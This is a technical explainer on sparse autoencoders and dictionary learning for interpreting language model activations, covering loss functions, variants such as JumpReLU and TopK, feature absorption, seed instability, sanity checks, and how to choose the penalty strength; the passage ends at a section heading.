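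Dictionary learning alternates between solving for the coefficients H and updating the features W. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, caps the number of nonzero coefficients per input instead of penalising their L1 norm. It updates each feature together with its nonzero coefficients, using the largest SVD component of the error left by the other features on the inputs that use that feature. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* presents online dictionary learning, which takes a few inputs at a time, solves the L1 problem for them, and updates W from running totals, so it never needs to store all of H.

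Both methods run a new optimisation for every input, which Barez and colleagues say does not scale to modern language models. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) predicts the coefficients in one step instead:

h = max(E(v − b) + a, 0), v̂ = b + Wh.

The matrix E is the *encoder*, W is the *decoder*, and a and b are bias vectors. Training adjusts all four together. If the solver above starts from h = 0, its first round gives max(μWᵀv − μλ, 0), which has the same form as the encoder's output. An SAE encoder is therefore like one round of the solver with learned weights.

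One round does not always give the exact solution. In the example, when λ is tiny, the best coefficient for w_3 is 1.41 times the smaller of the two activations, and no encoder of this form can compute that for every input. Weights of (1.41, 1.41) and a constant of −2.83 give the right coefficient for the activations (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), but for (4, 0) they give 2.83 instead of 0.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several classic methods before settling on an SAE. They wanted to train on billions of activation vectors, and they worried that a stronger solver might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE encoder computes each feature with one weighted sum and one nonlinear function, as a neuron in an MLP block does.

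### The loss, and what it makes sparse

The usual SAE loss is the average over inputs of

‖v − v̂‖² + λ(h_1‖w_1‖₂ + h_2‖w_2‖₂ + … + h_k‖w_k‖₂).

The penalty includes the L2 norm of each column of W so that rescaling cannot reduce it. Shrinking a coefficient h_c and enlarging its column w_c by the same factor leaves h_c‖w_c‖₂ unchanged.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) penalised the sum of the coefficients, each multiplied by the L2 norm of its feature vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and Bricken and colleagues instead fixed every feature vector at unit length and penalised the plain sum of the coefficients. Both versions give the same component the same penalty, which is λ times the L2 norm of its feature vector times the L1 norm of its coefficients over all inputs.

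The penalty encourages zeros in H but not in W, because it is the same whether a unit-length pattern involves one neuron or all of them. An SAE feature is therefore localised over inputs and usually dense over neurons. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script in a small transformer. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature's pattern over the layer's 512 neurons was spread out, with 27 entries of at least 0.1 in absolute value. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so inspecting single neurons would have missed the feature.

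### From small transformers to a production model

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models with 512 and 1,024 residual dimensions. Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many features as dimensions. They scored a feature by using one language model to describe it from text that activated it, and another to predict its activations on other text from that description. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

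By this measure, SAE features were much easier to interpret than residual coordinates, random directions or principal components in the early layers, but barely easier in the last layer. The researchers also changed features inside the model to alter which name it predicted at the end of a sentence, and needed fewer changes with SAE features than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty (λ = 0) did not have this advantage, which suggests that the advantage came from sparsity.

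The reconstructions lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's output, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 25.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion MLP activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The dictionaries had from 512 to 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 most closely. They found no single metric for judging whether an SAE was good. SAEs with hundreds of active features per token sometimes scored better than sparser ones on one candidate metric, which was based on the total information needed to describe the data.

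Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. In each SAE, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Some features were specific, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and others were abstract. Many responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

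| Features in the dictionary | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that were ever active.

### Shrinkage and dead features

The L1 penalty shrinks SAE coefficients just as it shrinks the entries of a component. Scaling the coefficients up after training does not fully solve the problem, because the penalty also affects which directions the encoder and decoder learn. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of this in trained SAEs.

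A *dead feature* is never or almost never active. If a feature's encoder sum is negative on every input, its coefficient is always zero. Small changes to its encoder weights then have no effect on the loss, so training cannot revive it. A penalty that is too strong early in training can cause this, as can starting weights that point away from the data. Barez and colleagues report that dead features can make up 10% to 50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. On MLP activations, Cunningham and colleagues sometimes trained twice as many features as neurons and found less than half of them active enough to interpret, so the usable features were fewer than the layer's neurons.

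Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by *resampling*, periodically resetting their encoder weights to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Another remedy is to raise λ gradually at the start of training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adds a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, which removed almost all dead features. However, the paper's baseline SAEs, trained with resampling or a gradual rise in λ, generally had no more dead features than the SAEs with the new term. Dead features are thus largely a training problem, whereas shrinkage follows from the L1 penalty itself.

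### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs

The L1 penalty helps determine which features are active, but it also distorts how active they are. The *Gated SAE* of Rajamanoharan and colleagues calculates these separately. Each feature has a gate that opens if the encoder sum is positive. If the gate is open, a second calculation gives the coefficient, using the same encoder direction but its own scale and constant. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's sum.

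The gate is a step function, which is flat on either side of the step, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for training it. A third loss term therefore trains the positive gate sums to reconstruct v as well, using a frozen copy of W. This increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%, so the researchers compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs that had 50% more features. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for a similar reconstruction. In a small blind study, human raters found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

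A *JumpReLU SAE* learns a threshold for each feature. A sum above the threshold passes through unchanged, and any other sum becomes zero. Training can then penalise the number of active features (L0) instead of their size, using an approximate gradient at the jump. A *TopK SAE* has no penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest sums for each input. A *BatchTopK SAE* applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. The table shows each rule applied to the encoder sums of two inputs, with five features.

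| Rule | First input: (5, 3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) | Second input: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1, then ReLU | (4, 2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 1 | (5, 3, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| TopK with two features | (5, 3, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0, 0) |
| BatchTopK with two per input on average | (5, 3, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU SAEs have achieved the best reconstruction for a given number of active features, but need the most tuning. They also report that better reconstruction does not reliably improve results on other tasks.

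### Feature absorption

All of these rules share a problem that comes from rewarding sparse coefficients. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and the word "short" along orthogonal unit directions p and q, so that the activation on the token "short" is p + q. An SAE with features p and q needs two coefficients of 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. If the second feature is instead (p + q)/√2, a single coefficient of √2 reconstructs the activation exactly, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. The number of active features also falls from two to one, so JumpReLU and TopK SAEs favour the merged feature too. Merging doesn't make reconstruction worse on other tokens, because "short" always starts with S and the SAE never needs q alone. Hoyer's double bars were merged for the same reason.

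The "starts with S" feature no longer activates on "short", although the network still represents that property there. This is called *feature absorption*. Chanin and colleagues, as summarised by Barez and colleagues, find it by training a classifier for the concept on labelled examples and looking for inputs where the classifier detects the concept but the general feature is inactive and a specific feature with an overlapping direction is active. The Arabic feature similarly missed some cases of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those cases. A researcher who uses a single SAE feature to detect a concept can therefore miss cases.

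### Different seeds give different features

If an SAE recovers a network's own features, it should recover the same ones each time it is trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature with a similarity of at least 0.7.

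Paulo and Belrose found that two SAE training runs shared 42% of their features for a dictionary of 32,768 features on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, and 30% for 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When they compared one Pythia run with eight others, about 35% of its features appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across runs than TopK SAEs, even with the same number of active features.

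Features found in only one run scored lower on average when a language model was used to explain them, but many scored well, including one for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss, which is not convex and has many local optima.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independent run, across several models, layers and SAE types. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

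They also found that unstable features reflect structure that recurs across runs. If several true features together occupy only a few dimensions, different runs can find the same small subspace but divide it into different directions. This is the freedom in choosing the matrix R from the introduction, limited to a small group of components. The result makes instability less damaging for explanations that rely on frequent features, but it helps less when a researcher wants a complete list of features or is looking for one rare concept.

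### Controls with random weights

Controls with random weights test whether an SAE's scores depend on what the network learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also gave interpretable features. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about its input tokens. An interpretable feature can therefore describe the text without being evidence that the network uses that information in any computation.

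Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- a frozen decoder, with every feature direction fixed at its random starting value
- a frozen encoder, which fixes the random directions that determine when each feature responds
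- a soft-frozen decoder, with every feature direction kept within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random start.

The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, with a dictionary of 73,728 features. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact in the model's output, such as which country a city is in, without affecting others.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
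|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing score (BatchTopK) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.88 for automatic interpretation, and the trained one scored 0.90. A classifier using one feature to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, reached an accuracy of 0.70 with either a frozen or a trained decoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

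The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is not entirely random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 fixes 64% of a feature's squared length, and training determines the rest. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on reconstruction and editing. The experiment is strong evidence that interpretability scores and single-feature classifiers are weak tests, but it does not show that SAE training learns nothing.

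Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When every direction was equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. TopK SAEs did best at finding known features in artificial data, but they were the less consistent kind across seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments on real networks. Neither test alone is therefore enough to rank the methods.

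### A network whose features are known

Artificial activations lack the correlations found in a real language model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 with the largest activations contribute to the output, each adding a fixed vector scaled by its activation. The output is therefore exactly a weighted sum of 8 vectors from a known dictionary of 8,192, as an SAE assumes.

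They trained an SAE on this output with 8,192 features, 8 of them active at a time. The average cosine similarity between each true vector and its most similar SAE feature was 0.465. If all the directions were random, the best match among 8,192 candidates in 256 dimensions would average about 0.23. The SAE found part of the structure, but even the closest feature was typically far from the true direction.

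A *transcoder* has the same design as an SAE but predicts the output of an MLP block from the block's input. It scored 0.709, with about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error. Its form resembles the sparse MLP block, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but it still did better than the SAE when the researchers changed the number of active features and when they used BatchTopK. They argue that an SAE can use any set of directions that reconstructs the output, whereas a transcoder must also reproduce how the output depends on the input.

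The neurons are the network's true units, but a neuron can still have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues had trained language models with very sparse activations and found that neurons could still be polysemantic. They explain why with an example of a single neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron is active in one context and about 0.7 if it is active in two, so training tends to give the neuron two meanings. In the model trained on children's stories, the neurons were fairly clear, with an automatic interpretation score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss. The model has only five layers, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

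### Replies and current practice

Many replies to these results defend SAEs without claiming that they recover a network's true features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued in 2024 that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false and the decomposition missed some of the computation. Paulo and Belrose, whose seed experiments are among the main evidence against a unique set of features, likewise regard an SAE as a practical way to divide up activations. Korznikov and Galichin's team describe their random baselines as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a case for abandoning SAEs.

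Bricken and colleagues offer a more direct defence, based on how features affect the model's output. An SAE is trained only on the activations of one layer, so training cannot select features for how later layers use them. Removing the Arabic feature made the model less likely to predict Arabic tokens, and an SAE trained on a second transformer with a different random initialisation found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the Arabic feature. These results are good evidence for that feature, which Bricken and colleagues chose partly because it was easy to test, but weaker evidence for the thousands of others, especially the rare ones.

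According to Barez and colleagues, the L1-penalised SAE is used mainly as a baseline by late 2026. The large public collections of SAEs for Google's Gemma models use JumpReLU, and the collection for Llama 3.1 8B uses TopK. For MLP blocks, Barez and colleagues recommend transcoders. They ask researchers to publish the share of dead features, the number of duplicates and the overlap between seeds alongside the reconstruction error, and to test each important feature by removing it or turning it on by itself. When the concept is known in advance, they think a classifier trained on labelled examples may be more reliable than searching a dictionary.

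Some researchers now change the network to suit the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while keeping the decoder's features nearly perpendicular. Each activation then has only one representation in terms of the features, and an SAE can recover it reliably. However, the features describe the fine-tuned model, which may compute some things differently from the original.

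## How reconstruction error grows with the penalty

A sparsity penalty makes a factorisation fit its data less closely. For a single component with known coefficients, the soft-thresholding rule gives the exact increase in reconstruction error. When both factors are unknown, or when an encoder predicts the coefficients, researchers have to measure it.

### One component with known coefficients

Take again a component with pattern w and coefficients h of unit length, and let c = Vh be the pattern that an unpenalised fit would choose. The squared error splits into two parts:

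‖V − whᵀ‖² = (‖V‖² − ‖c‖²) + ‖w − c‖².

The first part does not depend on w, so the penalty adds ‖w − c‖². Soft thresholding moves each surviving entry by λ and each removed entry by its full size, which is at most λ. The added error is therefore

Σ min(|c_i|, λ)²,

which equals λ² times the number of surviving entries plus the sum of squares of the removed ones.

The table applies the formula to c = (5, 3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2). The component's *energy*, the sum of its squared entries, is 34.56. The last column gives the error after refitting the surviving entries without the penalty.

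| λ | Entries kept | Added error | Added error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.20 (0.6%) | 0.04 (0.1%) |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.95 (2.7%) | 0.20 (0.6%) |
| 1 | 2 | 2.56 (7.4%) | 0.56 (1.6%) |
| 2 | 2 | 8.56 (24.8%) | 0.56 (1.6%) |
| 3 | 1 | 18.56 (53.7%) | 9.56 (27.7%) |

At λ = 1, refitting removes the shrinkage and reduces the reconstruction error from 7.4% of the energy to 1.6%. The remaining error comes from the three entries that the penalty set to zero.

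Raising λ from 0.6 to just under 3 removes no more entries, but the added error rises from 1.28 to almost 18.56. The penalised error rises smoothly, at a rate of 2λ times the number of remaining nonzero entries. The refitted error increases only when λ reaches the size of another entry c_i, and then it jumps by c_i². Two penalised fits with the same number of nonzero entries can therefore have very different errors, and the one with the smaller λ has the lower error.

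These figures measure distance from the data. If the true pattern were (5, 3, 0, 0, 0) and the three small entries were noise, the refitted component at λ = 1 would match the true pattern exactly, despite its added error of 0.56.

### When both factors are unknown

Some of this order survives when the fit has to find W and H together. Write the objective as E + λP, where E is the error term and P the penalty before multiplying by λ. Let E_1 and P_1 be the values at the best solution for strength λ_1, and E_2 and P_2 the values at the best solution for a larger strength λ_2. Each solution is the best for its own strength, so

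E_1 + λ_1P_1 ≤ E_2 + λ_1P_2 and E_2 + λ_2P_2 ≤ E_1 + λ_2P_1.

Adding the two inequalities gives P_2 ≤ P_1, and the first then gives E_1 ≤ E_2. The error at the optimum therefore never decreases as λ increases. But the argument assumes the best solution at each λ, and alternating algorithms often stop at a worse one. It also shows only that the L1 norm does not increase, so the number of nonzero entries can still rise.

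Wang and colleagues factorised brain recordings into 40 components. With alternating least squares, which they found unstable, adding a weak penalty lowered the squared error from 3.3% to 2.9% of the data's sum of squares. With HALS, a penalty strength of 100 raised the error from 0.8% to 3.4% and made the frequency-time patterns less sparse, with the share of near-zero entries falling from 33% to 4%.

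Proximal gradient behaved better, but most of the sparsity it gained came from components that vanished, leaving columns of zeros that count towards the sparsity of the whole factor. The last column of the table excludes these zero columns.

| Penalty strength | Squared error | Components left | Near-zero entries, all columns | Near-zero entries, surviving columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80% | 40.0 | 26% | 26% |
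| 50 | 0.84% | 39.0 | 32% | 30% |
| 100 | 1.01% | 35.7 | 38% | 30% |
| 200 | 1.50% | 27.3 | 51% | 28% |
| 300 | 2.09% | 21.2 | 60% | 25% |

As the penalty strength rose from 50 to 300, the reconstruction error more than doubled and the surviving patterns became slightly denser. The overall share of zeros alone would give the false impression that the penalty was localising the patterns.

With known coefficients, the penalty removes everything once its strength reaches the largest |c_i|, which is 5 in the example. Cohen and Leplat know of no such formula when the fit involves several factors, and of no theory linking the strength to the solution's sparsity like the one for the one-factor problem. Extra components give the penalty more to remove, but they can also split overlapping patterns into smaller pieces, so the same λ can give different errors and sparsities at different ranks.

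### Sparse nonnegative factorisations at matched sparsity

Because λ means something different in each method, a fair comparison fixes the sparsity and compares the errors. Gillis and Glineur (2009), in *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, did this for three ways of making NMF sparser. Their own method requires WH to be no larger than V in any entry. Any component an image uses must then be zero wherever the image is zero, as in an exact nonnegative factorisation. A global version fits all components at once, and a recursive version fits them one at a time, subtracting each from the data before fitting the next. They tuned the other two methods, Hoyer's projection and an L1 penalty on both factors, to roughly the same sparsity as their own results.

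Underapproximation is initially at a disadvantage because nearly all of its errors have the same sign. Every solution was therefore refitted with its zeros fixed, as in the one-component example, except that both factors could change. The table gives the best of ten runs on the CBCL faces with 49 components. Errors are shares of the sum of squared pixel values.

| Method | Zeros in W | Zeros in H | Error | Error after refitting |
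|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 0% | 0% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Plain NMF | 56% | 11% | 0.66% | 0.66% |
| Global underapproximation | 74% | 14% | 1.55% | 0.77% |
| L1 penalty, matched to global | 74% | 14% | 0.75% | 0.71% |
| Hoyer, matched to global | 69% | 6% | 0.87% | 0.77% |
| Recursive underapproximation | 53% | 52% | 2.70% | 1.19% |
| L1 penalty, matched to recursive | 50% | 50% | 1.05% | 0.90% |

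On these photographs, sparse components increased the error less than sparse coefficients did. Raising the share of zeros in W from 56% to 74% with the L1 penalty increased the refitted error by only about 8%. With half the entries of H at zero, the refitted error was 37% above that of plain NMF, even though W had slightly fewer zeros than before. Hoyer's code could match the sparseness of only one factor at a time, so its row is not an exact match.

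On the Swimmer drawings, the methods ranked differently by error than by how well they isolated body parts. Gillis and Glineur fitted eight components, too few for the 16 limb patterns and the torso. Plain NMF had an error of 16.3% and mixed several limbs in one component. An L1 penalty set to match the sparsity of the global method raised the error to 25.5%, but refitting cut it to 17.7%, so shrinkage caused most of the increase. The two underapproximation methods had the highest errors after refitting, 21.9% and 25.7%, but only they isolated single body parts.

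On the same drawings, strong L1 penalties sometimes reduced whole components to zero, and Gillis and Glineur had to restart those components. Hoyer's algorithm did not converge at the sparseness of 0.93 that the recursive method had reached.

Their third test, on 100 spectral images of the Hubble telescope, shows how much a local optimum can distort such comparisons. After refitting, the global method's error was about a seventh of plain NMF's. The global method's solution meets all of plain NMF's constraints and also has fixed zeros, so plain NMF could have reached the same error but stopped at a worse solution.

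### Active features and dictionary size in sparse autoencoders

For sparse autoencoders, the usual curve plots error against the average number of active features per token, s. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's residual stream and fitted a formula to the results. With k features in the dictionary, the share of variance left unexplained was about

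exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln s − 0.017 ln k − 0.042 ln s ln k) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln s).

The first term shrinks as a power of the dictionary size, and faster when more features are active. Doubling k cuts it by 11% at s = 32 and by 14% at s = 128. The second term does not depend on k at all. The formula gives these errors:

| Active features | 131,072 in the dictionary | 16.8 million | No limit on size |
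|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

Gao and colleagues had not expected an error floor. They suggest that some of the activation may be unstructured noise, or structure that a sum of sparse features does not capture. The formula describes only the range they tested, with s far below the number of residual dimensions. An infinitely large dictionary could store a separate feature for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, but a researcher would learn nothing from it. Low error at a given sparsity is therefore not enough to make a dictionary useful.

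Larger dictionaries also need more data. For GPT-4, the number of training tokens needed to converge grew roughly as k^0.65. Templeton and colleagues used a fixed L1 penalty strength of 5 on Claude 3 Sonnet and tracked the sum of the error and the penalty. This sum fell approximately as a power of compute when they divided the compute well between more features and longer training.

The trend does not hold everywhere. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that the test error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs rose with dictionary size on CUB, a dataset of about 12,000 bird photographs, when the number of active features was fixed at 32. Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries so that each smaller one can also reconstruct the data. Overfitting may explain the rise in error, since the dataset is small.

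### The L1 penalty and its replacements

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs on language models, comes with a public set of trained SAEs of several types and sizes. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) measured many of them again under one protocol. They recorded the squared error and the *spliced-in loss*, which is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. The table gives results for dictionaries of 4,096 features at layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

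| SAE | Active features | Squared error (× 100) | Rise in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 79 | 3.04 | 0.526 |
| JumpReLU | 75 | 1.98 | 0.221 |
| TopK | 80 | 1.91 | 0.222 |
| L1 penalty | 224 | 1.98 | 0.259 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 0.125 |

The L1 SAE needed 224 active features to match the squared error that JumpReLU reached with 75. Enlarging the dictionary also reduced the error, but by less than increasing the number of active features did. A TopK SAE with 65,536 features and 20 active had an error of 2.35, only slightly lower than the 2.50 for one with 4,096 features and 40 active.

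Shrinkage explains part of the L1 penalty's disadvantage. Gao and colleagues took trained SAEs, fixed the decoder and the choice of active features, and refitted only the nonzero coefficients. In L1 SAEs, the coefficients tended to grow and the error fell noticeably, but it remained higher than TopK's. This is consistent with evidence from Rajamanoharan and colleagues that the penalty also affects which directions an SAE learns.

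Yin and colleagues replaced the encoder's ReLU with a ratio of two polynomials whose coefficients they trained, which added 20 parameters to the whole SAE. They then trained all the weights further with a penalty on the number of active features. For an L1 SAE with 122 active features, the error fell from 2.60 to 1.69, whereas the same extra training with the ReLU kept in place reduced it only to 2.54. The trained function developed a steep rise just above zero, much like JumpReLU's jump. When they used an L1 penalty in the extra training, no penalty strength improved on the original curve, so the new function helped only with a penalty that does not shrink coefficients.

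Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak L1 penalty and then applying a TopK or JumpReLU rule to the trained SAE sometimes gave a lower error than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same sparsity. This fits the one-component example, where the smallest of the λ values that keep a given number of entries gives the lowest error.

These curves depend on the training procedure as well as the penalty. *Aligned Training* (2026) introduces a change to SAE training that adds no new settings to tune. The change improved the trade-off between sparsity and error for L1 SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested.

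*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared several types of transcoder and found that JumpReLU left 32.2% of the variance unexplained with 452 active features, while TopK applied to each layer left 27.6% with 360. The JumpReLU penalty faded as the number of active features approached its target, so training stalled above the target. JumpReLU also had 41% dead features, compared with 3% for TopK. A BatchTopK version left 27.0% unexplained during training. In use, with fixed thresholds instead of selection across a batch, it had only 289 active features and left 29.0% unexplained.

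### When squared error and the network's loss disagree

Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, but later layers depend on some directions more than others. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4) and the later layers depend only on the first neuron. The reconstruction (3, 2) has a squared error of 4 but leaves the output unchanged, while (2, 4) has a squared error of only 1 but changes the output.

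In the table for Pythia-160M, TopK with 160 active features has a lower squared error than JumpReLU with 155, but raises the model's loss more. The differences are small, though the same reversal appears at about 320 active features. Where the two measures differ more, they rank the SAEs in the same order but give gaps of different sizes. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 features and about 85 active, the L1 SAE's squared error was 27% higher than JumpReLU's, while its rise in loss was two and a half times as large. Squared error alone would greatly understate how much the L1 penalty raises the language model's loss.

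The clearest example comes from the SAEs that Yin and colleagues upgraded at every layer of GPT-2 small. At layer 3, the trained function cut the squared error by only 4% but the rise in loss by 64%, from 0.162 to 0.059. At layer 6, the reductions were 3% and 29%. The upgrade must have removed errors that the later layers are especially sensitive to and left most of the others in place.

Gao and colleagues saw the opposite pattern when they let a trained TopK SAE use many more active features than in training. The squared error became substantially worse, while the effect on the language model's loss was milder. Among SAEs that used the same number of active features in training and testing, the two measures tracked each other closely as the dictionary grew, but TopK SAEs still gave a lower loss than L1 SAEs with the same squared error.

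Researchers often report the loss as *loss recovered*, a scale that assigns 0% to replacing the activations with zeros and 100% to leaving them unchanged. This can make the loss look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream ruins a language model, so almost any reconstruction scores highly. The L1 SAE with 79 active features recovered 92.9% of the loss on Pythia-160M, yet it raised the loss by 0.526, which multiplies the model's perplexity by about 1.7. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% on GPT-4. As a more meaningful measure, they estimated that a language model without an SAE would need about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to reach the same loss.

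## How the penalty strength is chosen

The right penalty strength λ depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in V doubles the λ needed to produce the same zeros, so a value that works for one layer may remove every component in another. Researchers therefore need a range of values to search and a criterion for choosing among them.

### The usable range

With known coefficients, a component disappears once λ reaches its largest |c_i|. A similar bound holds when the fit has to find both factors, provided the penalty acts on W and the rows of H have unit length. The value c_i is the dot product of neuron i's row of V with h, and because h has length 1, |c_i| cannot exceed the length of neuron i's row. Neuron i therefore drops out of every component once λ reaches that length, and the whole factorisation becomes zero once λ reaches the length of the longest row. In V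 = [3 0; 0 2], the second neuron disappears at λ = 2 and the first at λ = 3. Just below the length of the longest row, the best fit is a single neuron, so useful values of λ are much smaller. Twice as much text of the same kind makes every row about 1.4 times as long, so it is safer to state λ as a fraction of the longest row's length.

Cohen and Leplat know of no such bound for objectives that penalise every factor. Finding one by trial and error is awkward, because a run that starts from small values can end at zero regardless of the penalty strength λ. It is safer to fit with a weak penalty first, then raise λ in steps, starting each fit from the previous solution.

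Because only the product of the two strengths matters, Cohen and Leplat recommend using the same strength for all factors. If the factors have very different lengths, they suggest dividing this strength by each factor's length. Suppose a component has a pattern over 500 channels and coefficients over 196,000 image positions. With equal strengths, balancing gives the pattern and the coefficients the same L1 norm, so the average pattern entry is 392 times as large as the average coefficient. Dividing by length makes the two averages equal.

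The noise sets a lower limit on λ. If the entries of V contain independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in each c_i also has standard deviation σ, because h has unit length. Among 500 entries with no signal, the largest is typically a little over 3σ, and a λ below that value leaves some of these entries in the component. In practice the limit is higher, because the fitted h adapts to the noise.

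### The bend in the error curve

The simplest method is to fit the data at many values of λ, plot the error against the number of nonzero entries, and look for the point beyond which removing more entries raises the error sharply. This assumes that the entries divide clearly into large and small ones, as they do in the pattern (5, 3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2). If we refit the remaining entries without the penalty at each λ, the error for this pattern stays low until the 3 is removed. Without refitting, the error rises smoothly, which makes the point hard to see.

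Many real curves have no bend. The error that Gao and colleagues measured for TopK SAEs falls smoothly as the number of active features increases, roughly as a sum of power laws. A power law has the same shape at every magnification, so its apparent bend moves when the researcher plots a wider range.

Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, similarly warn that scree plots slope downwards even when the data have no structure and every direction has the same true variance. These plots show the sizes of successive principal components, and researchers use them to choose how many to keep.

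### Fixing the sparsity itself

A researcher can also set the sparsity directly. Hoyer's projection gives every column of W a chosen sparseness score. At every training step, Shafran and colleagues kept the largest 1% of entries in each column, by absolute value, and set the others to zero. For GPT-2 Small, which has fewer neurons per layer, they kept 5%. A TopK SAE fixes the number of active features for each input. These settings do not depend on the scale of the activations or the number of inputs, and Hoyer's projection and the percentage cutoff cannot remove a whole component.

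However, they impose the same sparsity on every component or input. Spratling's narrow and wide bars exposed this weakness in Hoyer's method. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a 1% rule keeps 100 neurons per component, whether the concept involves 5 neurons or 500.

The researcher still needs a reason to choose one value over another. Shafran and colleagues compared 1%, 5% and 10% by how well the components performed in later tests.

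### When the number of active features is wrong

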